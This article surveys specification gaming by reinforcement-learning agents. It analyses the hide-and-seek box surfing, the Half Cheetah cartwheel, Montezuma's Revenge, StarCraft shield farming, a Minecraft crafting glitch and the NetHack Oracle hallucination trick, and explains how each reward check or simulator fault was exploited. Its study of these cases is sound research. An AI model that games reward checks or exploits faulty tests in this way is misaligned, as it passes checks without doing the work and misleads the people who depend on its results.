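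Fixing one fault can also expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each arrangement with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search found low energies by breaking a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The case is listed in the collection under badly specified goals because the model supplied the score, but it would fit equally well under simulator errors because the model also stood in for the laws of physics.

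### Strange movement that obeys the simulated physics

The same collection contains many odd gaits that don't depend on an error in the engine. Before the swimmers, Sims had tried to evolve walking creatures by rewarding their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. A falling tower moves its center sideways by about half its height, so a 20-metre tower averages a metre per second over the test. The energy for the fall comes from the simulation starting the tower upright. Sims solved the problem by giving the creatures time to collapse before measuring their speed.

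Peter Krcah had similar trouble evolving creatures that jump. Krcah first rewarded the greatest height of a creature's center of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never left the ground. Krcah then rewarded how high the creature's lowest block rose, and the best scores were almost ten times as high as before. They came from tall poles with heavy heads, which kicked off slightly, fell headfirst and swung their feet into the air. The physics worked as intended in both versions, but the rule for measuring a jump was flawed.

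Some gaits that look like bugs are legitimate solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for ways a six-legged robot could keep walking after damage. They classified gaits by how often each foot touched the ground and assumed that no gait would work without foot contact. The search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Sometimes a behavior works around a bug rather than exploiting it. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved a controller for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. In a new version of the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before because an error had disabled the arm's main motor. The successful controllers turned the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot around, and repeated this until the arm reached the target. Although the movement revealed the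 bug, it didn't exploit it, because the bug made reward harder to earn.

Watching a video is not a reliable way to distinguish these cases from engine errors. A somersaulting tower and a vibrating soft robot both look wrong, and in both cases the score correctly reflects the distance covered. They differ in where the energy comes from, which a researcher can check by tracking energy through the simulation or rerunning the same behavior with a shorter time step. Shorter steps would weaken the soft robot's vibration, but the tower would still fall over.

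### The cartwheeling Half Cheetah

The main MuJoCo case with a single learning agent, rather than hide-and-seek teams, is harder to classify. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) studied how much an agent improves when a program, rather than an expert, chooses its hyperparameters. These are settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust.

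They used an algorithm called PETS (Probabilistic Ensembles with Trajectory Sampling). A PETS agent trains several neural networks to predict how the robot will respond to its actions. It chooses actions with a planner instead of a policy network. The planner generates many possible action sequences, uses the networks to predict the reward of each, and concentrates its search around the best ones. Prediction errors can make the planner choose worse actions, but they cannot raise the reported scores, because those scores come from running the chosen actions in MuJoCo.

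Each agent trained for 300 episodes of 1,000 actions. The team divided the hyperparameters into those for training the networks and those for planning, and compared four search methods. Random search tried 40 fixed combinations. Hyperband also sampled fixed combinations but dropped weak ones early. Population-based training ran 40 agents in parallel and changed their settings during training. Every five episodes, the worst fifth of the agents copied the networks, training data and settings of the best fifth, and most of the copies then received slightly altered settings. The fourth method did the same but could also return to earlier successful agents. All four methods scored an agent by its average return over its latest three episodes, so the search was a second process optimizing the same reward, which didn't measure gait.

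On Half Cheetah, the tuned agents' final returns were about ten times those of agents with expert-chosen settings. Some of the tuned agents had learned to cartwheel continuously, which the paper calls a rolling gait. The five best agents from population-based training averaged returns of around 50,000. Under the standard reward rule, this is about 50 points per action, or an average speed of roughly 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour). Agents that ran normally typically scored around 10,000, or about 10 metres per second, which is close to the top speed of a human sprinter.

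Some agents went so fast that the simulation stopped with a numerical overflow. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the same work, reproduces a typical MuJoCo warning that the simulation was unstable, with an infinite, undefined or enormous acceleration at 40.42 seconds. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a training curve once a third of the agents it covered had failed with this error. The simulator also broke when they tuned all the settings together and when they retrained agents with the best settings from the search.

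The gait was hard to discover because an agent has to fall before it can roll. A fall does not end a Half Cheetah episode, so a stumbling agent can go on to learn a cartwheel, but at first it scores lower than one that runs. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the planning settings and allowed a return to earlier agents, good runners replaced the stumbling agents, and the whole population learned to run fast without discovering the roll. In another test, agents that planned only a few steps ahead did well in the first ten episodes but never found the faster gaits. In the search over network-training settings, scores fell by 75 percent when agents copied the best performers' networks and settings without their recorded experience.

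The two accounts seem to differ on whether the bug caused the robot's extreme speed or resulted from it. Zhang and colleagues write in a figure caption that their algorithm discovered a bug in the Half Cheetah environment that lets the forward speed rise to infinity. Lambert and colleagues describe the cartwheels as building up speed until "the simulator can't keep up and breaks". Neither account includes a comparison of the robot's energy with the work its motors did, so we can't tell which is right.

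The cartwheel need not involve a simulation error. Motors can make a jointed body roll, and rolling may well be faster than running. The overflow is a simulation error, but it ends the run, so it does not explain the high scores. It is unclear whether errors also affected the period in between, when the robot was moving at tens of metres per second and still collecting reward.

The physics in that range is questionable. A wheel with a radius of half a metre that rolls at 50 metres per second turns about 57 degrees in each 0.01-second time step. A robot cartwheeling at that rate would complete a turn in six or seven steps, and its feet could pass well into the ground before the engine registered a contact. According to MuJoCo's documentation, its default integrator also diverges when linked parts rotate fast. Some of the speed above an ordinary cartwheel therefore probably came from numerical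 error, though nobody has measured how much.

The tenfold gain comes from a plot of the highest average score reached so far, over five evaluations, so any later decline would not show. Half Cheetah was the only one of the five tasks in which the simulator broke. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, tuning raised the final return by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and gains on the simpler tasks were smaller. Most of the gain on Half Cheetah therefore came from switching to a different gait rather than from better running.

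Zhang and colleagues present the broken simulator as a sign of their agent's success. In the blog post, Lambert and colleagues add that the field was using MuJoCo scores as a substitute for real-world performance, which left its progress "vulnerable to being gamed", and they call for new simulators and tasks. An easier first check would be to rerun the best agents with a time step of 0.001 seconds. If they still reached 50 metres per second, the cartwheel would be a strange but valid solution to the task as simulated. If they slowed down sharply, the difference would show how much of the score had come from errors in the engine.

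## Hide-and-seek agents and the MuJoCo physics engine

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The seekers learned to stand on a box and move it around the arena. The researchers could explain why this well-known exploit worked, and its cause is clearer than that of the Half Cheetah's cartwheel, another MuJoCo exploit. However, accounts of the study differ on whether it was a bug.

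### The game and its reward

Each team has one to three agents. The arena contains fixed walls and rooms, along with boxes and ramps that agents can move, and the layout changes from game to game. At every time step, an agent can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab an object just in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see only what is in front of them and in their line of sight, but they also have sensors that measure the distance to their surroundings.

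A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 40 percent, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite reward. An agent that leaves the play area receives a penalty of −10, but there are no rewards or penalties for using boxes or ramps or for building shelters.

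Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives a slightly different rule, in which seekers lose a point if they have found nobody by the end of the round. The agents actually receive a reward at every step, so a seeker's total reward depends on how early it finds a hider and how long it keeps the hider in view.

Baker and colleagues trained both teams through self-play, so each side faced opponents that were also learning. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a gradient-based method that limits how much a policy can change in one update, and ran the experiment with three random seeds.

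In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so two teams that improve at the same rate can keep earning the same rewards. For this reason, OpenAI calls reward an insufficient measure of progress in its account of the project, and it adds that statistics on how far objects move can also be ambiguous. The researchers had to look at the games to learn what strategy the agents were using.

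### Six strategies in 458 million games

The agents went through six strategies, each a response to the one before. The table gives the approximate number of games played before each appeared. The first five counts come from Baker and colleagues, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine. Quanta also puts the start of box surfing at almost 390 million games, slightly later than Baker and colleagues do.

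| Strategy | Team | Total games |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into forts with a ramp | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps out of reach | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | 458 million |

The hiders first built forts by blocking doorways with boxes or closing off a space in the open. The seekers then learned to push a ramp against a fort, climb it and drop in. The hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase and locking them there. They often had to work together, because one hider could not always lock the ramps and build the fort in time.

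The researchers had expected these first four strategies and thought the ramp defense would be the last. In their default setup, the agents took about 132 million games and 34 hours of training to reach it. At that pace, box surfing would have appeared after about four days, so the researchers would have missed it by more than two days if they had stopped at the ramp defense. This timing agrees with what project leader Bowen Baker told Thor Benson for a 2019 report in the news site Inverse, which gives the total as nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running in parallel. Baker also said that box surfing was probably the team's biggest surprise.

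### How an agent rides a box

The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and the hiders have locked the ramps at the edge of the arena. Agents can still climb a locked ramp, so the seeker drags a box to one, climbs up and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and uses its ordinary move action, which slides the box along with it. From the top, it can see over the walls of a shelter or drop inside.

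This works because the move action applies a force to the agent's body whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Let m be the mass of the seeker, M the mass of the box, F the force of the move action and R the resistance of the floor. The grip makes the two bodies move as one, so

(m + M) · a = F − R

and the pair accelerates whenever F is greater than R. The same equation describes, to a good approximation, a seeker that stands on the floor and drags the box behind it.

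For a person on a real crate, F would be missing from this equation. People move forward by pushing backward on whatever is under their feet, so someone standing on a crate would push it backward as hard as it pushed them forward. The two forces would cancel out for the pair as a whole, and the rider could travel on the crate only by jerking it along in small hops.

The simulation leaves out the backward push. This matters only when an agent stands on something movable, since the push wouldn't move the floor. Hide-and-seek agents had little reason to stand on movable objects until the hiders began locking the ramps away.

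The reward makes the maneuver very profitable. If the fort keeps the hiders out of sight for the whole game, each seeker scores −144. Suppose instead that a seeker spends the first 60 rewarded steps fetching a box and riding it to the fort, then keeps a hider in view for the other 84. Its return is

−60 + 84 = +24

which is 168 points better. More generally, a seeker that gains lasting sight of a hider after t rewarded steps scores 144 − 2t, so it comes out ahead if it gets there within 72 steps. A policy that managed the 60-step ride in only one game out of ten, and otherwise found nobody, would still gain about 17 points per game on average. The reward is correct throughout, because the seeker really does have the hider in view.

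### The hiders' answer to box surfing

The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building their shelter. A seeker can still climb onto a locked box but cannot move it, so the move action takes it only as far as the edge. This defense took roughly 70 to 80 million games to appear, compared with 10 million for the ramp defense. One likely reason is that the hiders gain little until they have locked nearly all the boxes, because the seekers can use any they can still reach. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defense, probably because a team of one or two often had too little time to lock everything.

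### Endless running, missing ramps and launches

OpenAI published a list of four surprising behaviors. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced the list in 2019, and Dharna and colleagues quote part of it. Box surfing is the first behavior on the list, and the other three have different causes.

In early versions of the game, the ground stretched out forever. Some hiders picked up an object during the preparation phase and ran away, holding it between themselves and the seekers. With a head start of 96 steps, a hider that can match the seekers' speed can stay ahead of them, and a seeker directly behind sees only the object. A team that stays hidden this way earns +144, the highest possible return.

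Accounts differ on how common this was. According to the OpenAI list, hiders learned it "in rare cases" and ran with a box. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders ran with a wall and would always win. These statements are compatible if few policies learned the trick but those that did were unbeatable.

The researchers fixed it by building walls around the play area and adding the penalty for agents that leave it. Dharna and colleagues suppose the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls. They say it depends on how far an agent strays, whereas Baker and colleagues report a flat −10. Either way, the penalty is far larger than the single point a hider can earn in one step.

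**Hiders removing ramps.** Hiders then learned to force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner of the play area at a certain angle. According to Quanta Magazine, the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but it did not always stop a ramp. MuJoCo's contacts are soft, so a hard enough push can press one body into another. Once a ramp is more than halfway through a wall, the force that separates them may well push it out on the far side, though OpenAI does not analyze the forces in its account.

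The earlier repair probably made this exploit more valuable. On an endless plane, seekers could have fetched a ramp that hiders had dragged away. With a wall in the way and a penalty for crossing it, they lose the ramp for the rest of the game. Because seekers need a ramp to get onto a box, hiders who reliably pushed out every ramp would have stopped both ramp climbing and box surfing without removing or locking any boxes.

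Baker and colleagues used another remedy in a smaller version of the game, which has a single room in one corner of the arena. Its reward penalizes agents for leaving the arena or taking objects out of it. *AutoDIME* (2022), a study of automatic environment design, used a slightly modified version in which hiders and seekers lose 10 points for either. The penalty discourages the behavior but does not fix the fault in the contact calculation.

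Seekers found that if they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they could shoot upward. OpenAI described this trick in a post on the day of publication and said in another that the agents used tools to "break our simulated physics". The Sociable preserves both posts. A ramp can launch a running agent without any physics bug, but the agent's speed limits the height. An agent moving at 3 metres per second that converts all of its kinetic energy into height rises by v²/2g, or about 46 centimetres. The move action can add some energy while the agent is still climbing the ramp. Any further height would have to come from the contact forces between the agent, the ramp and the wall, and OpenAI published no measurements showing how much did.

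### A bug or an unforeseen mechanic

Pushing a ramp through a wall is clearly an engine error, since the walls were there to keep objects in. The launches probably involve an engine error too, given how OpenAI described them. Endless running required no malfunction, because the agents ran across open ground that the designers had forgotten to enclose.

Box surfing is harder to classify. The argument for calling it a bug is that the missing backward push lets a seeker and its box gain momentum from nothing. Baker and colleagues lean toward this view in their paper's closing discussion, where they list surfing on boxes without touching the ground as an example of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment's design. They also suggest research into better ways of avoiding such unwanted behavior. Dharna and colleagues go further and call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator.

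On the other hand, nothing malfunctioned during box surfing. The move action was written to push the agent's body, and it did so on a box just as it did on the floor. Many video games let players steer in mid-air, and their players don't consider this a defect. Hide-and-seek was also unrealistic in other ways, since agents grab objects without hands and lock them so that no opponent can move them. Quanta Magazine points out that no rule prohibited climbing on boxes. *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), an article republished by the World Economic Forum, calls box surfing "an unintended feature of the game world", and OpenAI wrote of strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The researchers had fixed the endless running, but they left box surfing in and presented it as the fifth of their six strategies.

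Whether box surfing is a bug exploit depends on what the designers meant the move action to represent. If they meant a general ability to push oneself through space, the game works as intended and box surfing is a clever strategy. If they meant walking, the game departs from their intent whenever an agent stands on something movable. Walking fits the evidence better, because the researchers were surprised by box surfing and later listed it as an inaccuracy. Box surfing therefore counts as a bug exploit, though less clearly than the missing ramps do.

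Calling it a MuJoCo bug is still a mistake. MuJoCo takes the applied forces as an input and does not distinguish a force that represents legs from any other. In its list, OpenAI correctly attributes the problem to the way the agents move. Dharna and colleagues added the words "in MuJoCo" in square brackets when they quoted it. The fault lay in the environment that OpenAI had built on top of the engine, so a more accurate engine would not have removed it. OpenAI could have fixed it by applying an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent stands on. Agents on the floor could then have dragged boxes as before, while a seeker on top of a box would have stayed in place.

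### What the agents needed to get that far

Whether agents found the later strategies depended heavily on how the researchers trained them, including the batch size. This is the number of short stretches of play used in each update of the network. When the researchers cut it from the default of 64,000 to 32,000, agents needed about as many games to reach the ramp defense, though training took longer. With 16,000 or 8,000, agents never reached it in the allotted games.

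A plausible explanation is that small batches contain too few examples of rare successes. If a useful new behavior turns up in one stretch out of 10,000, a batch of 64,000 stretches contains about six examples, while a batch of 8,000 usually contains one or none. Random variation in the rest of the batch can easily obscure the effect of a single example. A laboratory with a smaller budget could have trained agents in the same environment, watched them build forts and climb ramps, and concluded that the simulation had no serious faults.

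Progress also depended on the information available to the learning algorithm during training. PPO uses a second network to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation, and OpenAI let this network use information about objects and agents hidden from the agent's view. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent itself could see, training with the same amount of computation never got past ramp use. When they gave each agent its own lock instead of one that the whole team could open, learning required far more games.

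The emergence of all six strategies also depended on variety in the games. By default, the team sizes, number of objects, starting positions and room layouts all varied at random. With less randomization, fewer of the strategies appeared, and in some cases the hiders learned a simpler one, running away while using boxes as movable shields. This resembles endless running, but in a smaller space.

The Atari games would suggest otherwise. Repeatability helps an agent exploit a bug that depends on exact timing, such as the Q\*bert glitch. Box surfing does not depend on timing and works wherever there is a box and a ramp, so a seeker that has learned it can use it in any layout. Randomization discourages strategies that fit only one layout but leaves those that work in all of them, including exploits of a fault present everywhere. The appendix experiments compared how far the agents progressed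 rather than how many bugs they found, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

### How well later studies confirm it

Later work has reproduced the first four strategies more firmly than the last two. *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) tested a large-scale training system on hide-and-seek and reported reaching the same solution as OpenAI up to five times faster. The paper describes a progression of strategies that ends with the hiders locking the ramps. The work is also not fully independent of OpenAI's, because Yi Wu was an author of both papers.

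*AutoDIME* and *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) both found four phases in the one-room version of the game, without box surfing. This absence is not evidence against the original result. The second study's game had only one box, which started inside the room with the hiders while the seeker started outside, so the seeker could not surf to the shelter on it while it blocked the door.

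The evidence for box surfing itself therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's three runs, its videos, and the environment code it released. These show that the behavior occurred and why it was possible, but they are weaker evidence of how often other agents would find it. Even if all three runs had reached the final strategy, a success rate as low as 37 percent per run would be compatible with that result at the usual 95 percent level.

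Agents that start with general knowledge learn the ordinary strategies much faster. *AgentGarten* (2026) tested the game on foundation models, which were pretrained on large amounts of existing data. After each round, the agents wrote playbooks for the next round based on what they had learned. They began building shelters and using ramps within a handful of games, compared with 25 million and 100 million games respectively in OpenAI's experiment. Anyone who knows what walls and ramps are for could think of these strategies in advance. But box surfing relies on a peculiarity of one simulation that contradicts ordinary experience, so an agent would have to discover it by trying it or by reading the code.

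### Competition as a cause of exploits and a defense against them

The seekers discovered box surfing only after the hiders had blocked their other ways of winning. While ramps were available, a seeker could reach the hiders without riding a box. Once the ramps were locked and the fort was closed, a seeker scored −144 no matter what it did, so trying odd things with boxes did not lower its score. Half Cheetah agents that already ran well, by contrast, lost reward when they stumbled toward a cartwheel. A strong opponent can force an agent to abandon a strategy it has settled into, which a fixed task does not do.

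OpenAI made a partial comparison with agents that had no opponents and were rewarded for reaching states they had rarely visited, a common way to encourage exploration. These agents pushed objects around without apparent purpose, and they did less with the objects when the description of the state was more detailed. Competition thus produced more organized behavior than a reward for novelty did. However, the researchers judged this by watching the agents and did not count the simulation faults each group found.

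Competition can also limit an exploit by giving an opponent a reason to stop it. No other agent lost points when the Q\*bert policy sat in its blinking level, so nothing in training worked against the glitch. In hide-and-seek, for every step that a seeker spent looking down from a box, the hiders scored two points fewer than if they had stayed hidden, and they learned to prevent it without help from the researchers.

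This kind of defense works only if the game allows a countermeasure. Hiders could lock boxes, but seekers could not recover a ramp from behind the outer wall. The best countermeasure may also be another exploit. For the hiders, forcing the ramps out of the arena was a better defense against box surfing than locking the boxes, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. The defense also leaves the underlying fault in place. If seekers stopped surfing because the boxes were always locked, hiders could save time by no longer locking them, and surfing would become useful again.

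*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) shows that self-play can fit agents too narrowly to their current opponents. It trained two agents, Pink and Green, to compete for territory, also with PPO. After 8,000 games, Pink won 73.5 percent of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6 percent of them, while its win rate against Green stayed near 50 percent. Each agent had adapted to the other's habits at the expense of playing well in general, which their win rates against each other did not reveal. The paper recommends regularly testing agents against a fixed opponent that is not part of the training. A stable balance between hiders and seekers would likewise not show that either team could cope with an exploit it had not recently faced.

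Competitors can also gain by cooperating when there are more than two of them. Dharna and colleagues describe a case involving PAIRED, a training method in which one agent, the adversary, sets challenges for two players. The adversary and one of the players both receive more reward the further that player outscores its rival. The adversary was supposed to find tasks that were difficult but possible. When the researchers let it apply forces to the joints of a simulated robot, it appeared to recognize which player it was facing, pushed harder against the rival and made the task easier for its partner. How it told them apart remains uncertain. The hide-and-seek teams could not benefit from such an alliance with each other, because every point for one team was a point against the other.

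## Reports from other games, and what collections of anecdotes can show

Outsiders can check the Q\*bert, Half Cheetah and hide-and-seek exploits against published scores, videos or code. Most reports of exploits in other games are shorter and depend on what the researchers chose to record, but they cover faults in more parts of the software, including the code that decides whether an agent has completed its task.

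### A key that came back in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms, collects keys and jewels for points, and avoids traps and monsters. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. To reach the first key, an agent has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder.

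Salimans and Chen recorded one game by a human player and had the agent start its episodes near the end of that recording. Once the agent matched the human's score from that point on in at least 20 percent of its attempts, they moved the starting point back a little, repeating this until the agent played from the beginning. To see why this helps, suppose a reward requires N correct choices between two actions, and any wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. Finding the reward by guessing takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps, while working backward takes about N steps for each of N positions, or N² in total. For N = 20, guessing takes about a million steps and working backward takes about 400.

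The reward was the game's score. The trained agent reached 74,500 in about twelve minutes of play, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration, and picked up more diamonds. Nearly nine minutes into the game, a key reappeared, which let the agent take a route that was not in the demonstration.

OpenAI, where the work was done, published two explanations. *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the notes that accompany the code, says the agent exploits "a flaw in the emulator". In their paper that December, Salimans and Chen instead called it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explained that enough time had passed for the key to return. The paper also said that learning time is proportional to N², correcting OpenAI's July announcement, *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), which had said it was proportional to N.

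The later explanation is probably the right one. The tree search that found an endless-points bug in this game also relied on the first room's key coming back after a while, and a timed reappearance looks intentional. Waiting for the key on a real console would show whether the emulator plays any part. If the programmers meant the key to return, the agent learned a rule of the game that its trainers did not know, rather than exploiting a bug.

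This is also a single result. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs, which ruled out repeating it to measure consistency. OpenAI also reports that some runs never converged and that the successful one had to be restarted from a saved copy halfway through.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind began in 2018, includes clearer cases of faults in game programs. In the same game, an agent called Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that kept it in the treasure room at the end of a level, where it could collect points indefinitely. The game should have moved on but did not, as in Q\*bert's blinking level. In a Sonic game, an agent trained with PPO slipped through the walls of a level, which let it keep moving right and score more. PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games, was about to lose at ice hockey when it used a bug to make an opposing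 player disappear, and so got a draw.

### StarCraft II units and two different rewards

Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the set of small battles in which units ran out of the wrapper's area of control, found another exploit under a different reward. One version of the reward was based on damage, measured as the hit points and shield points that enemy units lost. Units of one StarCraft race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped finishing these enemies off and instead let the shields recover, then shot them down again.

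For example, an enemy with 100 hit points and 50 shield points is worth 150 if the agents kill it at once, but 600 if they strip its shield ten times before killing it. The game worked as intended, and the flaw was in the scoring rule, as in CoastRunners. The researchers patched the exploit, though Dharna and colleagues do not describe how. Rewarding each shield point only once would have removed the incentive.

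The agents escaped the battlefield when they were trained without this extra reward for damage. Each unit had its own agent, which learned only from the outcome of the battle. To win reliably by fighting, all the agents had to learn to aim, retreat and concentrate their fire, but they could hand the fight to StarCraft's built-in program just by moving in one direction. A team that happened to drift over the boundary would have won more often than one that stayed and fought badly, so training would have reinforced the drift.

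The researchers noticed the exploit by watching battles and then repaired the boundary. They could also have caught it by testing a simple script that walks every unit straight out of the area. The script would have won about as often as the trained agents, which would have shown that the networks were contributing little.

The order of the two exploits is uncertain. Dharna and colleagues present them as a sequence in which fixing one fault led the agents to exploit the next. Jakob Foerster, in his own account, places the escape in the first experiments without the damage reward and does not mention the shields.

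Code that runs a contest can also fail because it overlooks a possible ending. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 2008 study by Salge and colleagues, who evolved players for a strategy game and were more likely to discard those that lost. Several players evolved ways to crash the game, because a crash did not count as a loss. Counting it as one would have removed the advantage.

### Minecraft items that nobody had crafted

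In Minecraft, players gather materials and make tools in a fixed order. They turn wood into a crafting table, use the table to make a wooden pickaxe, and then work up to better tools. Getting a diamond takes a person around ten minutes of continuous play, which is far too long a sequence of actions for an agent to complete by chance.

OpenAI's Video PreTraining project (2022) began with human play. The team recorded a small number of Minecraft games together with the players' key presses and mouse movements, and trained a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This model then labeled a huge collection of online Minecraft videos. Another network learned from the labeled videos to imitate the players, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The team then trained this network further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining particular items.

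The reward check accepted an item once it appeared in the inventory. Because of a glitch in Minecraft, an item can appear there without having been made if a player clicks on it in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the game has filled in the crafting grid. The game records no crafting event, uses up no materials and does not let the player use the item. The agent learned to collect rewards for these items but then could not progress, because making a pickaxe requires a usable crafting table. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that this was the main reason the agent failed to learn even the steps that lead to a pickaxe.

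The agent did not learn to rely on the glitch when the team started from another network, the "early-game model", trained only on the first few minutes of human games. People spend those minutes making crafting tables and simple tools. The researchers hypothesize that this training gave the network a stronger tendency to craft properly from the outset. Dharna and colleagues add that an agent that often reaches the later tools has a reason to avoid the glitch, since a phantom table prevents it from earning larger rewards.

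A small calculation shows how the two ideas fit together. Suppose the check pays r for a crafting table and the glitch always works. Proper crafting succeeds with probability q, and a real table leads to further rewards worth V on average. Proper crafting pays better if

q · (r + V) > r, or equivalently V > r · (1 − q) / q

An agent that crafts properly one time in five needs V to be more than four times r, while one that succeeds four times in five needs V to be only more than a quarter of r. The early-game model probably started with a higher q and a higher V, so the same faulty check harmed it less.

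The comparison supports the hypothesis but does not rule out other causes. The early-game model may also have used the recipe book differently and so encountered the glitch less often. Dharna and colleagues do not mention correcting the check itself, which could have looked for the crafting event that the game was already recording.

### An Oracle that was not there

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player types commands and reads a map made of text symbols. The NetHack Learning Environment adapts it for training agents, and one of its tasks rewards an agent for reaching the Oracle, a character found between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent must fight, manage supplies and find the way down to get there, and earlier learning methods had often failed to reach it.

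Martin Klissarov and colleagues tried the task in 2024 with a method they call Motif. They trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of progress in NetHack, then used the reward model's output to train an agent. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, more often than any earlier agent. But when the researchers examined its games, they found that it stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called the yellow mold.

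Eating a yellow mold makes the player hallucinate. While this lasts, every monster on the map keeps changing its appearance at random. The success check looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so the agent only had to stay near some monster until it briefly looked like the Oracle. If each change picks one of n appearances with equal probability, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in k steps is

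P = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

If there are 400 possible appearances, an agent that spends about 200 steps beside a monster has a 40 percent chance of seeing the one it needs. This doesn't require the skills the task was supposed to measure.

Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, and it fools human players too. The fault was in the check, not in the game, because the check read the symbol on the map rather than the identity of the creature behind it. Dharna and colleagues describe no fix, but checking the creature's identity, or not counting successes during a hallucination, would close the loophole.

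Earlier methods tested in this environment had not found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues speculate that Motif explored more deeply and so reached rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, since an agent has to find, kill and eat the mold before the trick can work. NetHack agents have also failed in a simpler way, without deep exploration or a faulty check. In a 2021 competition scored on game points, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of trying to win.

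### Where "correctly computed" becomes hard to apply

In NetHack, whether the reward was correct depends on whether the written rule is the code or the task description. The code looks for an Oracle symbol beside the agent, and the symbol was there, so by that rule the reward was correct. But the task as described was to reach the Oracle, and the agent was standing next to some other monster on the first level.

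The task description is a better standard than the code for judging whether a reward is incorrect. Every program returns what its code returns, so if the code were the standard, no reward could be incorrect, not even the bonus that Ant robots received for being "healthy" after they had fallen. Judged by the task description, Minecraft and NetHack both had errors in the reward check.

Task descriptions can be ambiguous, however. "Obtain a crafting table" might mean that a table appears in the inventory or that the player has one to use. Few designers would accept the first meaning once they knew the item was useless, but they may not have thought about the difference until an agent exposed it. The problem arises because both checks rely on a sign of the event, an icon in one game and a symbol in the other. In human play the sign and the event nearly always occur together, but the exploit produces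 the sign without the event.

Q\*bert and box surfing do not have this problem, because the Q\*bert agent was rewarded directly for scoring points and the seeker for seeing a hider.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a robot task whose bug could be classed as a fault in either the simulated world or the reward. An agent called R2D3 was supposed to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. Because of a bug, it could press an object against the sensor in a precise way that left the sensor active after contact had ended. If the sensor is a piece of equipment in the simulated world, the reward for keeping it active was correct, and a designer would fix the faulty sensor. If the sensor is only the program's way of checking whether the blocks are stacked, the check was wrong, and a designer would replace it with a direct test of the blocks' positions.

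### How the collections were made

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the organizers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in the field. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. The people behind each selected story became coauthors. Few of these results had appeared in print. The organizers explain that researchers tend to see an exploit as an obstacle, so they fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the second result. They add that surprise is subjective and doesn't fit easily into a scientific paper.

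Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has looser entry rules. Anyone can submit a case, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition. The list had 30 entries in April 2018 and 62 in a copy from April 2024. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term in *Specification gaming* as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". That covers badly chosen rewards as well as bugs, and only about a third of the entries depend on a programming fault in a game or simulator. The original sources range from journal articles to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backward because it had no bumper sensors on its back.

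Dharna and colleagues published their 26 anecdotes in August 2026. Their open call asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached researchers who had already told them a suitable story, for instance over drinks at a conference. They supplied a sample anecdote as a guide to length, detail and "surprise factor". Contributors could read the paper before final publication.

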